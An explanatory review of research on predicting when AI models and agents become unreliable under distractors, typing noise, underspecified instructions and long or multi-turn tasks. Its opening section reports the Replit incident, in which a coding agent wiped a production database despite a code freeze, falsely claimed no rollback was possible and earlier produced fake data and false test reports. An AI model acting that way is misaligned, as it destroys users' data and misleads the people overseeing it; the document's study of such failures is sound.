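# Predicting when AI models become unreliable under noisy input, unclear goals and long tasks

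## What it means to predict a breaking point

Large language models are programs that generate text in response to text. An agent is a language model with access to tools, so its output can also run a command, edit a file or book a flight. Developers mostly judge both by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers, and report the share of tasks solved. Benchmark tasks tend to be shorter, cleaner and more complete than much real work. A model with a high score can still fail when its input contains irrelevant material, its instructions are incomplete, or the job takes many steps. Researchers try to find the point at which a model becomes unreliable. They also try to predict that point before anyone runs the model, which is much harder.

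An incident from July 2025 shows that a failure can be only partly predicted. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, had spent nine days building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit, mainly by describing what he wanted in plain English. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change, and according to SaaStr he had given eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent still ran commands that wiped the live production database, which held 1,206 records of executives and about as many company profiles. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent then wrongly stated that no rollback was possible, and that Lemkin recovered the data himself.

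When Lemkin asked the agent why, it wrote that it had panicked after database queries returned no results. This explanation deserves little weight, because a language model can generate a plausible motive for almost anything, whether or not that motive contributed to what happened.

Much about the session was knowable before the database was deleted. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) gives a day-by-day account in which Lemkin was complaining of fake data and false test reports before the deletion. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* dates his complaints about "rogue changes" to the day before. The worst possible outcome was also foreseeable, because development and production shared one database and the agent could write to it. Lemkin had not realised this, but anyone who had could have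 identified the danger without any theory of language models. Nobody could have worked out which command would do the damage, on which day, or how many such sessions out of a thousand would end the same way.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, they propose twelve measures of reliability and argue that two kinds of test could have exposed the Replit agent's weakness before release. One rates how severe an agent's errors are, and the other rewords its tasks to see whether a ban on deleting the database still holds. Their argument is plausible, but they made it in hindsight, matching tests to a failure they already knew about. Their experiments covered other agents, so the paper gives no figure for how often the Replit agent would have failed.

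Replit restricted the agent's access instead of trying to predict its failures. Its documentation now states that the agent cannot modify the production database, though for most apps it can read live data through a read-only copy. This restriction works however often the agent goes wrong, and where it is possible it is probably better than any prediction. But an airline that wants an agent to issue refunds can't block it from issuing them, so the airline needs to know how often the refunds will be wrong.

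### Capability and reliability

The Replit agent could write software, as Lemkin had a prototype within hours. Capability is what a model can do in at least some attempts. Reliability is how dependably the model does it over repeated attempts and under changed conditions. An average score does not separate the two.

Suppose two systems attempt the same ten tasks. System A always solves nine and always fails the tenth. System B solves each task with probability 0.9, independently on every attempt. Both score 90% on average, but they differ on pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that k independent attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. The better-known pass@k is the probability that at least one of the k attempts succeeds.

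| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on one attempt | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| pass^5 (all five attempts succeed) | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| pass@5 (at least one of five succeeds) | 0.90 | 0.99999 |

For A, nine tasks contribute 1 and one contributes 0, so pass^k is 0.90 for every k. For B, every task contributes 0.9^5, so pass^5 is 0.59. Any other way of spreading a 90% average over the tasks gives a pass^5 between these two values.

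Only A's owner can plan around failures, by giving the tenth task to a person. Rabanser and colleagues make the same point about models of equal accuracy, where debugging and guardrails are possible only if the set of failures is fixed and identifiable rather than shifting. Running each of ten fixed tasks once is enough to find the one A fails, but when new tasks arrive every day, the owner needs a rule for predicting which of them resemble the tenth. B can still be useful if someone can easily check each answer and a wrong attempt does no harm, because five tries will almost always produce a right one. It is a poor choice for actions that nobody can undo.

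Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k in *τ-bench* for customer service agents, which should treat customers with the same request alike. They estimated it by running a task n times and computing the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. If six of eight runs succeed, for example, 6 of the 56 possible groups of five contain only successes, so the estimate is 0.11. Raising 6/8 to the fifth power instead gives 0.24, and estimates made this way are too high on average.

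Their best-known result is for GPT-4o, which other models have long since overtaken. On simulated shop requests it succeeded about 61% of the time on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If GPT-4o had been like system B, with a 61% chance on every task, pass^8 would have been about 2%. If it had been like system A, pass^8 would have stayed at 61%. The actual figure is between the two, so GPT-4o was nearly certain to succeed on some tasks and had roughly even odds on others, which the average alone could not have shown. The measure is still in use. *T1-Bench* (2026), a newer benchmark for agents, reports both pass@k and pass^k.

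In τ-bench, the request and the database stay the same from run to run, and only the wording of the conversation and the agent's choices vary. A high pass^k therefore does not measure how the agent performs when conditions get worse, and the same limit applies to all such figures.

### Noisy input, unclear goals and long tasks

Conditions can get worse in many ways, and most of the research concerns three. The first is noisy input. The simplest form of noise is a distractor, which is material irrelevant to the answer, such as a sentence about the weather in an arithmetic problem. For agents, noise includes more than distractors. *AgentPerturb* (2026) altered four things an agent receives, each in three ways: the user's words, the procedures to follow, the context carried over from earlier, and the descriptions of its tools. The alterations consistently lowered performance. Agents rarely questioned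 an altered input and frequently passed corrupted information along. The most harmful alteration varied with the task environment, so a weakness measured in one environment may not hold in another.

A goal is unclear when the instruction is underspecified, meaning that it fits several different results and the user wants only some of them. "Clean up the customer table" might mean merging duplicates, correcting the spelling or deleting inactive accounts. The Replit incident was not a case of this, because the instruction "no more changes" leaves little room for interpretation.

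Long tasks give errors more chances to occur. Researchers measure length in steps, in items to process, or in the time a skilled person would need. The "time horizon" figures that often appear in the news use the last of these. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) gave models growing numbers of items to handle in a single request. Every model got worse, and at 1,000 items or more, none succeeded more than 40% of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Adding items also makes the text longer, so the study had to examine the two effects together. Experiments in this field often have this problem, because increasing one stress increases another. Lemkin's session had run for over 100 hours when the agent deleted the database, and the agent had apparently just met unexpected empty results. Length and odd input may both have contributed, but the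 public record doesn't separate their effects.

### Where performance breaks

A breaking point is the amount of a stress at which the success rate falls below a stated level, so it can depend on the level chosen. Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly with no distractors and loses one percentage point with each irrelevant sentence added. It breaks at the sixth sentence for a user who needs 90% accuracy and at the forty-sixth for a user who needs only 50%. If another model stays at 95% through thirty irrelevant sentences and drops to 10% at the thirty-first, its breaking point is thirty-one sentences for both users.

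Gradual declines and sudden drops in reliability call for different kinds of forecast. When reliability declines gradually, tests with ten irrelevant sentences help predict performance with twenty. But a model can perform well in every test before a sudden drop, so extrapolating from those results past the drop gives a forecast that seems well supported but is wrong.

Published breaking points also depend on the baseline researchers use. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) defines a "Collapse Point" as the first of five severity levels at which a model's accuracy drops below 80% of its starting accuracy. Under conflicting instructions, two of the four models collapsed at level five, one at level four and one at level two. None collapsed under rewording that kept the meaning. Because the threshold is relative, a model that starts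 at 95% accuracy collapses below 76%, while one that starts at 50% collapses below 40%. The weaker model could therefore have a later collapse point even if it were less accurate at every level.

A breaking point also depends on the scale used to measure stress. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) uses two scales. The first measures changes to task descriptions and runs from 0 to 0.3, with synonyms at 0.1, reordering and distractors added at 0.2, and paraphrases and corrections at 0.3. The second is the share of tool calls made to fail, from 5% to 30%, which an engineer could compare with the failure rate of a real service. The description scale is harder to interpret because it is a weighted sum of the changes applied. A setting of 0.2 need not be twice as hard as 0.1 in any sense that carries over to another set of tasks, so a breaking point of 0.2 reflects ReliabilityBench more than the model.

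Model performance does sometimes drop abruptly as a task gets harder. In *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), models answered questions about increasingly large networks of points and links. In one setting, Gemma-4-31B's score for exact answers fell from 25.0 to 0.0 between a tenth and a quarter of the full stress. DeepSeek-V3.2's fell from 33.3 to 8.3 between a quarter and a half. This is partly because the required output for larger networks exceeds the number of tokens (the small units of text that models produce) allowed for it, so the answer is incomplete. Someone who knew that limit and the length of the required output could have calculated this part of the drop without running the models, but few abrupt drops are likely to be this easy to predict.

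A smooth curve can also hide sharp breaking points. If each of a hundred tasks breaks down abruptly, but at a different point, their average performance will decline gradually. That average is accurate, but someone with one task to do can't use it to predict where that task will break down.

### Three things to predict, and how to test a prediction

"Predicting failure" can mean several things, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. The most modest aim is to predict how the success rate over many tasks changes as a stress grows. This suffices for a company deciding whether a model is good enough for a whole class of work.

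Predicting the outcome of a particular task is harder, but users need this prediction to decide whether to step in. A model's stated confidence can provide one such warning. On GAIA, a benchmark of open-ended research questions, Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models had become better at estimating their overall success rate but not at telling which individual tasks they would fail.

The frequency of very rare failures is a separate question. Suppose an agent deletes a database once in 10,000 sessions. A tester who runs 1,000 sessions has about a 90% chance of seeing no deletion, but a service that hosts 100,000 sessions will have ten on average. Failures this rare barely change an average score, which is why Rabanser and colleagues keep safety violations out of their overall reliability score and call them a "tail phenomenon". The published accounts of the Replit incident can't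 be used to calculate a rate, because they don't say how many comparable sessions ended without a deletion. For the same reason, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) uses incident reports to classify causes but declines to calculate rates from them.

To test any of the three kinds of prediction, researchers fit a rule to some models and conditions, record its forecast for others, and then run those to see whether the forecast holds. Fitting a curve to existing results is not enough, because a curve with enough adjustable numbers can fit nearly any results.

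It also matters whether the trial used new tasks, new stress levels or new models. A rule may hold for new tasks of the same type but fail at a higher level of stress, or hold at every level for one model but fail for another. For example, two of the four models given conflicting instructions lasted until level five. A researcher who had studied only those two would have predicted level five for the other two as well, and would have been wrong about both.

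Transfer to new models is especially important in practice because the models keep changing. Pan and colleagues hold that once the developer changes the model, the prompt or a tool, earlier evidence of reliability no longer holds for the affected parts, which need testing again. A rule that works only for the model it came from doesn't reduce this retesting. A useful rule also has to predict better than simply assuming that the next model will break where the last one did.

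## Irrelevant sentences in the input: a measured curve and a theorem

Irrelevant sentences are convenient to study because a researcher can count them and add them one at a time without changing the correct answer. For *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 100 school arithmetic problems and inserted one irrelevant sentence before the final question in each. In a problem that asks for Jessica's age, for example, the added sentence compares her age with that of another girl's father twenty years ago. They varied the topic, names and numbers in the sentence to produce 58,052 versions.

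The tested models, Codex and GPT-3.5, are long obsolete, but the pattern is still instructive. Of the original problems it could solve, each model solved every altered version of at most 18%. With 20 attempts at each altered problem, at least one answer was right in up to 99.7% of cases, so the models could still solve the problems, but not reliably. The results depended on how much wording the extra sentence shared with the problem, while the size of its numbers made little difference.

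Much of the measured harm from an added sentence depends on whether it is truly irrelevant, which can be hard to judge. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple found that one added clause cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9% to 63.0%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (March 2026) repeated the test with new clauses in the same style, written by Claude Opus 4.6, and found almost the same drop. GPT-5.5 then checked that each clause had no bearing on the answer, and it passed only 117 of 945. One rejected clause mentioned a later ruling that three of a player's baskets were worth two points instead of three, which could well change the player's total.

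On the 117 clauses that passed, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between zero and two percentage points, too little to distinguish from no loss. The sample is small, and a second checking model often disagreed with GPT-5.5, but the drop also disappeared on the larger set that the second model accepted. Most of the original drop probably came from models interpreting an ambiguous question in a reasonable way.

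### Counting distractors in GSM-DC

*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) removes this doubt by generating each problem from a dependency graph. Each point in the graph is a quantity, and each arrow leads from one quantity to another that depends on it. A program picks a path that leads to the answer, attaches quantities that the answer does not depend on, turns the arrows into sentences and shuffles the sentences.

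The GSM-DC benchmark lets researchers vary the number of reasoning steps separately from the number of distractors, which are irrelevant by construction. In a short example, Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets, Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, and the question is how many Zion Markets Science Park has. A distractor might give the number of supermarkets on Engineering Campus.

Six models attempted problems with 1 to 15 distractors and 2 to 5 reasoning steps, with 100 problems for each combination. A program checked each written solution and gave credit only if every equation was correct and used only quantities already defined in the solution. All six models' scores fell as distractors increased, and they fell more steeply on problems with more steps. At five steps, Grok-3-Beta's score fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%.

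This scoring is stricter than most users would be. The problems use arithmetic modulo 5, in which only the remainder after division by five counts, so 3 + 4 makes 2. In one published failure, GPT-4o-mini chose all the right quantities but calculated 3 − 4 as 0 instead of 4. The program marked the solution wrong, although distractors played no part in the error. Accuracy on the final answer alone also declined but stayed higher, so a user who needs only the answer would reach the breaking point later.

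### Why the power law fails

Yang and colleagues propose that the error rate is roughly proportional to m^δ, where m is the number of distractors and the exponent δ measures a model's sensitivity to them. For Grok-3-Beta they report a δ of about 0.11 at two steps and 0.49 at five. Doubling the distractors would then raise the error rate by about 8% at two steps and 40% at five. A formula like this would let a developer measure the error at one or two distractor counts and calculate the rest.

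The formula does not fit the paper's own figures. At five steps, Grok-3-Beta's error rate rose from 57% with one distractor to 81% with 15. That is a factor of 1.42, or about 15^0.13, so the exponent between these endpoints is about 0.13. An exponent of 0.49 would multiply the error rate by 3.8, to 215%, and the predicted rate would already exceed 100% at four distractors. Chance variation can't account for the gap, because with 100 problems per condition the 0.13 is uncertain by only about 0.07 either way.

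The paper defines the quantity it fits as the error rate, but the exponents may describe something else, such as the odds of an error. Between the same endpoints, the odds rise with an exponent of 0.43 for Grok-3-Beta but above 1 for GPT-4.1, which doesn't match the paper's description of the two models' slopes as similar. The paper also calls the fit rough and gives neither the fitting method nor the range of distractors it covers. The exponents are not a sound basis for a forecast until someone can reproduce them.

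Even the recalculated exponent transfers badly between models. GPT-4.1 started with an error rate of 74%. Multiplying that by Grok-3-Beta's factor of 1.42 gives 105%, which is impossible, and the actual rate was 98%. Any rising power law for an error rate must eventually fail, because the rate cannot exceed 100%. Error rates did rise with more distractors in all six models, so a developer can reasonably expect the same of a seventh. But the developer cannot use the curve to predict how many distractors it will take for the seventh model to fall below a required accuracy.

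Training can also prevent most of the drop in accuracy that distractors cause. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on problems of up to 15 steps. After training without distractors, it solved 82% of clean problems in that range but only 36% of problems with distractors. After training on heavily distracting problems, it solved 82% of clean problems and 78% of those with distractors. How much distractors lower accuracy therefore depends heavily on what a model was trained on, which outsiders rarely know for commercial models.

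Training on problems with distractors helped much less with longer problems. One version of the model solved 73% of problems with distractors when they had up to 15 steps, 33% at 16 steps and 6% at 22. Here the length of the longest training problem was a fair guide to where accuracy would drop sharply.

### A ceiling on accuracy

*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit on a model's accuracy from assumptions about how the model selects evidence. Language models use attention, a mechanism that scores each part of the input for relevance and converts the scores into shares that add up to one. A part with a higher score gets a larger share and has more influence on the output.

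The theorem concerns one decisive piece of evidence among N distractors. The distractors' scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the noise scale. The evidence scores at most γ above that mean. Higher scores receive larger shares, and the temperature τ controls how strongly they dominate. If the evidence's share is below a threshold ρ, the model's accuracy is at most a₀, which might be the accuracy of guessing.

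The derivation has three steps. First, consider the evidence and a single distractor with score Z. The evidence's share is at most 1/(1 + e^((Z − γ)/τ)), and further distractors can only reduce it. This share falls to ρ when Z reaches the level

b = γ + τ ln((1 − ρ)/ρ).

With a threshold of one half, the logarithm is zero, so b equals γ. A distractor that ties with the evidence then gets at least half of the attention the two receive.

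Second, one distractor stays below b with probability Φ(b/σ), where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. Because the scores are independent, all N stay below it with probability Φ(b/σ)^N. Third, if any distractor exceeds b, accuracy is at most a₀. If none does, the theorem generously allows perfect accuracy. Together these give

accuracy ≤ a₀ + (1 − a₀) × Φ(b/σ)^N.

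Suppose chance accuracy is 0, the threshold is one half and the noise scale is 1. With a margin of 3, a single distractor stays below the evidence 99.865% of the time. For 100 distractors the bound is 0.99865^100, or 87%, and for 1,000 it is 26%. The table gives the highest accuracy the bound allows for three margins, and the margin needed for the bound to reach 90%.

| Distractors | Margin 3 | Margin 3.5 | Margin 4 | Margin needed to permit 90% |
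|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87% | 98% | 99.7% | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 26% | 79% | 97% | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | below 0.1% | 10% | 73% | 4.3 |

The required margin grows slowly but without limit, roughly as σ√(2 ln N), so a model with any fixed margin must fail once there are enough distractors.

The bound can predict failure but not success. If the assumptions hold and the ceiling is 26%, accuracy can't be higher. But even a ceiling of 90% doesn't guarantee any level of accuracy, because the theorem covers only the case in which one distractor beats the evidence. Many weak distractors can also collectively dilute attention. With 1,000 distractors, a temperature of 1 and a margin of 3.7, the evidence typically receives only about 2% of the attention, far below the threshold of one half. Accuracy would then be close to zero even though the bound is 90%. The evidence would need a margin of about 7.4 to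 receive half of the attention. Ghaffari and colleagues acknowledge dilution as a second cause of failure but leave it out of the formula. A model may also fail by attending to the right sentence and then miscalculating.

Using even the pessimistic half of the forecast requires knowing the margin quite precisely. With 1,000 distractors, raising the margin from 3 to 3.5 raises the ceiling from 26% to 79%. A real model has no single margin. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model that Ghaffari and colleagues examined, has 272 separate sets of attention scores, and users of most commercial models cannot see such scores.

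The distractor scores also departed from the theorem's assumptions. In both Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3-8B they did not follow the bell curve, and at 100 distractors they were not independent. The highest scores were often near the theoretical value, but Gemma's averaged 4.18 at 50 distractors, where the theory gives 2.80. Ghaffari and colleagues offer the theorem as a diagnostic, "not as a calibrated predictor for a specific model".

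### Decoys that nobody could tell apart

In a first test, Ghaffari and colleagues hid a fact among 100 to 1,000 sentences, most of them from a novel. Several decoy sentences used the same phrasing but gave a different value. GPT-4o found the right value in all ten trials with 100 sentences and in eight of ten at each of 300, 500 and 1,000. Every wrong answer was one of the decoy values.

This result only weakly supports the theorem. Two lost trials in ten could easily be luck, and the score stopped falling after 300 sentences. The fitted curve levels off at 78%, whereas the theorem's floor is the accuracy a model would have without usable evidence, which would be much lower if it were guessing among several values. The experiment also added ordinary prose while keeping the decoys, so the number of serious competitors may hardly have grown.

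Gemma-3-4B had to report a secret code stated in one sentence of its input. It never failed with up to 400 unrelated sentences, or with up to 100 distractors that gave numbers under another label, such as "backup code". But when every distractor repeated the sentence stating the code with only the number changed, accuracy fell to between 0% and 7%. Ghaffari and colleagues then fixed the total at 50 distractors and varied how many copied the sentence in this way, with 15 trials at each setting.

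| Near-identical decoys | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 35 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured accuracy | 100% | 67% | 33% | 40% | 7% | 13% | 7% | 7% | 0% |
| Accuracy from guessing | 100% | 50% | 33% | 25% | 17% | 9% | 5% | 3% | 2% |

The second row shows the expected score from picking one of the candidate codes at random. With k decoys this is 1/(k + 1), and the measured scores stay close to it. Nothing in the text marks the true code, so even a person with perfect attention could do no better. The experiment is therefore closer to a test of an underspecified instruction, and it can't show that the decoys overpowered the model's attention. A label as slight as "backup" was enough to prevent the failure.

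In another of their experiments, the name in each record is enough to identify the right one. With 300 records in the input, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 answered every question correctly when the other records were unrelated. When the other records had the same form but clearly different names, accuracy was 89% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 97% for GPT-4.1. When the other records had the same form and the right person's surname, accuracy was 100% and 98%, respectively.

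Only Claude Sonnet 4's drop was statistically significant, and it amounts to four errors in 36 calls. Still, the order of difficulty was the reverse of what one would predict from the similarity of the names. The N in the theorem counts only distractors that compete seriously with the evidence, and these results suggest that such distractors are hard to identify before running the model.

The theorem's practical prediction did better. If a filter passes only the K most promising passages to the model, K replaces N in the bound, but the filter sometimes discards evidence the model needs. Ghaffari and colleagues tested this trade-off with GPT-4.1 on questions that each need two supporting passages. Without a filter, accuracy fell from 66% to 57% as the input grew from about 29 passages to about 3,700.

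On the longest inputs, a filter that kept 16 passages raised accuracy from about 60% to 71% on questions where it kept both supporting passages. But it dropped at least one of them 21% of the time, so the overall gain was only two points. Keeping 192 passages increased the overall gain to seven points, which is borderline statistically significant with 100 questions. The theorem correctly predicted that removing irrelevant passages would help and losing supporting ones would hurt, but it could not predict by how much.

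### Other disturbances, other breaking points

A model that handles irrelevant sentences well may still fail on misspelled ones. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* applies seven kinds of disturbance, each at up to five levels, to the same 100 school arithmetic problems. The kinds are rewording, typing noise, changed formatting, irrelevant sentences, on-topic padding, conflicting instructions, and changes that make the question unanswerable. After automatic checks, 4,473 test problems remained.

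GPT-4o mini collapsed at the first level of irrelevant sentences and the third level of padding, but withstood typing noise at every level. Phi-4-mini, a small open model, collapsed at the second level of typing noise and withstood both irrelevant sentences and padding. The two stronger models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, withstood all three. No model collapsed under changed formatting.

Level two of typing noise may differ in severity from level two of padding, because for most kinds of noise the study assigns levels by how much of the text has changed, with different cut-offs for each kind. The contrast between GPT-4o mini and Phi-4-mini still holds, because both received identical tests. It shows that no single robustness score could rank the two models correctly for both typing noise and irrelevant sentences. Starting accuracy, which was 72% for Phi-4-mini and 89% for GPT-4o mini, could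 not predict both rankings either. These results all come from one type of task.

The five levels of unanswerable questions are five different defects, so they do not form a scale. The models usually detected missing essential information. When a question had an impossible premise, the three stronger models detected the problem only 7% to 8% of the time and otherwise calculated an answer. Phi-4-mini detected it 47% of the time.

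Typing noise did far more damage in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026). Zhu, Zhang and colleagues changed one character in 5% to 30% of the words, by replacing it with a neighbouring key's character or swapping two adjacent letters. Across four small open models and four benchmarks, average accuracy fell from 74% on clean text to below 40% at the highest rate. Adding fillers such as "um" and "you know" had almost no effect. Larger models were also affected by typing errors. With neighbouring-key errors in a tenth of the words, GPT-5.4 lost 9.3 points without extended reasoning and 14.7 with it.

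The two studies seem to conflict, since three of the four models in the graded tests withstood typing noise at every level. This is probably because the graded tests left every number intact, whereas Zhu and colleagues found that most failures on school arithmetic involved numbers. A reader can correct "expkains", but if typing errors also change digits, the reader can't recover a 5 that has become a 6. Breaking points for one kind of typing noise may not apply to another, even when both studies report the noise as a percentage of words.

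Misspelled words break into unusual tokens, which software can count before the model runs. Zhu and colleagues also found that, across 4,160 examples, this fragmentation was the best single predictor of whether a correct answer would turn wrong. The evidence was weaker in a direct comparison on 500 problems. Key errors and letter swaps caused the same fragmentation, yet Llama-3.1-8B scored 64% with key errors and 68% with swaps. It scored 66% with harmless padding of the same length. Fragmentation seems useful for identifying inputs at risk, but not for calculating how far accuracy will fall.

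### Harder distractors and newer models

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) went beyond school arithmetic and tested seven models on eleven sets of tasks, including document search, competition mathematics, questions about social bias, and customer service with tools. Each task had a clean version and versions with a random document, a random chat history, or a "hard negative", a distractor that another model had written to resemble the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score fell by 9% with random documents and by 38% with hard negatives. The largest drop was 81%, for a small version of DeepSeek-R1.

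Lee and colleagues average the results with the harmonic mean, which makes these drops look larger because the lowest scores dominate it. The small DeepSeek model's score on one customer service task fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With an ordinary average, that model's average score drops by 45% instead of 81%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 29% instead of 38%. Lee and colleagues also write that random text is enough to disturb a model's alignment, and cite Gemini 2.5 Pro's fall from 94% to 60.5% on the questions about bias. But their results table lists that fall under hard negatives, and the score with random documents was 90%.

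Ambiguity may again explain some of the harm from hard negatives. Lee and colleagues removed distractors that might help a model solve the task, which came to 2.7% of the data. That check might miss distractors that reasonably change the answer, and such clauses were the majority in the re-run of Apple's test.

Performance on clean tasks was a poor guide to robustness. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best clean score, but hard negatives lowered its score by a larger proportion than they lowered gpt-oss-120b's. The worst kind of distractor varied by model. On one set of document questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 81% with random documents and 33% with hard negatives, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 41% with random documents and 63% with hard negatives. The effect also depended on the task. On competition mathematics, hard negatives lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score only from 88% to 83%. A forecast based on one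 model or one type of task would have been badly wrong for others.

The effect of model size may be more regular. *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) examines how strongly a word in the context competes with the right answer, as when "The capital of Germany is Munich" comes before a question about Germany's capital. The strength of this competition follows a power law in model size. With each tenfold increase in size, it falls by about half for false statements like this one and by about a quarter for true but related statements. For meaningless context, such as the single word "Telescope", it grows with size. The power law could help predict how a larger model will behave, but it describes competition between words and does not give a success rate.

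Irrelevant text can still make the newest models much less accurate on some questions, even when their average accuracy barely changes. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of questions from four benchmarks, and asked each question 20 times with the extra text and 20 times without. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any benchmark, and GPT-5.4's by at most 2.1. But on the general knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro, accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by an average of 26 points for GPT-5.4 and 10 for GPT-5.5, after subtracting what random variation would produce. Improvements on other questions offset these losses in the average.

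Even a small amount of reasoning before answering greatly reduced these shifts for GPT-5.4, although typing errors hurt the same model more when it reasoned. Letting a model think longer can therefore help or hurt, depending on the kind of noise.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict which questions the extra text would affect. Results from other models did not help, because the changes in one model were on average uncorrelated with those in another. A model's inconsistency on a question without the extra text modestly predicted how much its accuracy would change (a correlation of 0.21), but not whether it would rise or fall.

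Testing a model with a little noise helped predict the effects of somewhat more noise, but not of much more. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens of made-up words had a correlation of 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens, but only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000. A developer who tests with a few irrelevant words will learn very little about which questions the model will get wrong in a long document.

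## Instructions given piece by piece in conversation

In the experiments with irrelevant material, the input contained everything the model needed from the start. In conversation, people often begin with an underspecified request and add details over the next few turns. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured how this affects reliability. Laban and colleagues published a revised version under the same title in 2026, and its figures replace the earlier ones where the two differ.

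The researchers took about 600 instructions from existing benchmarks. The tasks were writing Python functions, querying databases, calling software tools, solving school arithmetic problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. A language model cut each instruction into pieces, which the researchers checked and edited by hand.

In one arithmetic problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is when he will have 60. He gains 12 an hour after melting, so the answer is five hours. The problem is split into five pieces. The first is only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The other four, in order, are that the fight is with his sister, that he makes 20 an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that has seen only the first four pieces would calculate three hours, which is reasonable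 without the melting rate but wrong for the full problem.

GPT-4o-mini played the user. It had all the pieces of the instruction, revealed at most one per turn, and chose and reworded each to suit the conversation. The model under test got no warning that more details would follow. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out, and only its best answer counted. This scoring favours the conversations, because a model could answer several times in a conversation but only once when it received the full instruction. Fifteen models attempted each instruction ten times in each condition, for a total of over 200,000 conversations.

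As a control, the models also received all the pieces at once, as a list in a single message. Their scores averaged 95.1% of those for the original instructions, so lost information or changed wording can't explain a large drop in conversation. The figure is high partly because Laban and colleagues had discarded instructions whose list version scored below 80% of the original, but a fair comparison needs this filter. The control doesn't separate the effect of details arriving late from the effect of having the model's own earlier replies in the input.

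### How large the drop is

Scores fell in 87 of the 88 combinations of model and task. Averaged over models and tasks, the loss was 39% of the full-instruction score. The first version also gives 35% in a figure caption, which the revised version changes to 39%.

Both versions also describe a fall from 90% to 65%, or 25 percentage points. In the results table, however, the average score over all entries falls from about 67 to about 40. This drop is similar in points but starts much lower, because even strong models score poorly on captions and summaries.

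To find out what kind of loss this is, Laban and colleagues compared the ten runs of each instruction. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of the ten scores, a measure of near-best performance. Unreliability is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, the gap between near-best and near-worst runs. They averaged both measures over all instructions. The following example, adapted from the paper, has ten instructions with ten runs each, and every run scores either 0 or 100.

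| | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions: nine always solved, one never | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| In pieces, case 1: six always solved, four never | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| In pieces, case 2: nine solved six or seven times in ten, one never | 60 | 90 | 90 |

The average falls by the same amount in both cases, but only in the second can the model still solve nine of the ten.

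The actual results were closer to the second case, with aptitude falling 16% and unreliability rising 112%. In the paper's chart of the 15 models, the average near-best score fell from about 76 to 65, while the average near-worst score fell from about 53 to 15.

These measures make the contrast look sharper than it is. On a task scored right or wrong, a model that succeeds in two runs out of ten already has an aptitude of 100, so if its success rate fell from 100% to 20%, the whole loss would count as unreliability. "Aptitude" here means little more than being capable of the task. Still, the result shows that many failures were not tied to particular instructions, so a second conversation about the same task may well succeed.

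Reducing the randomness of the model's output does not make it reliable in conversation. At the lowest setting, GPT-4o's unreliability on full instructions fell from 17.8 to 2.8. In conversation it remained about 30, even when the simulated user was also at its lowest setting. Small differences in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

Whether an instruction is split matters more than how many pieces it is split into. In a smaller test, Laban and colleagues split 31 complex instructions into two to eight pieces. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 with the whole instruction, 49 with two pieces and 71 with eight. Testing a model only on single messages would miss this increase.

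### Answering too early

Laban and colleagues trace much of the loss to premature answers. The model guesses the missing details, gives a complete answer, and then builds on that answer when the real details arrive. On programming and arithmetic, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the first answer came in the first fifth of the turns and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. On the other four tasks, models usually answered at the first turn, so early and late answers could not be compared.

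Correct programs written in conversation were also 27% longer than those written from full instructions, perhaps because parts of the earlier guesses remained in them. Neither finding proves that early answers cause failure, because a model may answer early more often on problems it would misread anyway.

Li, Li and colleagues tested the cause more directly in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026). They took finished conversations on the same six kinds of task, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations with five models, the average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577. Scores averaged about 0.19 lower with divided instructions than with full ones, so removing the earlier replies closed about a seventh of the gap.

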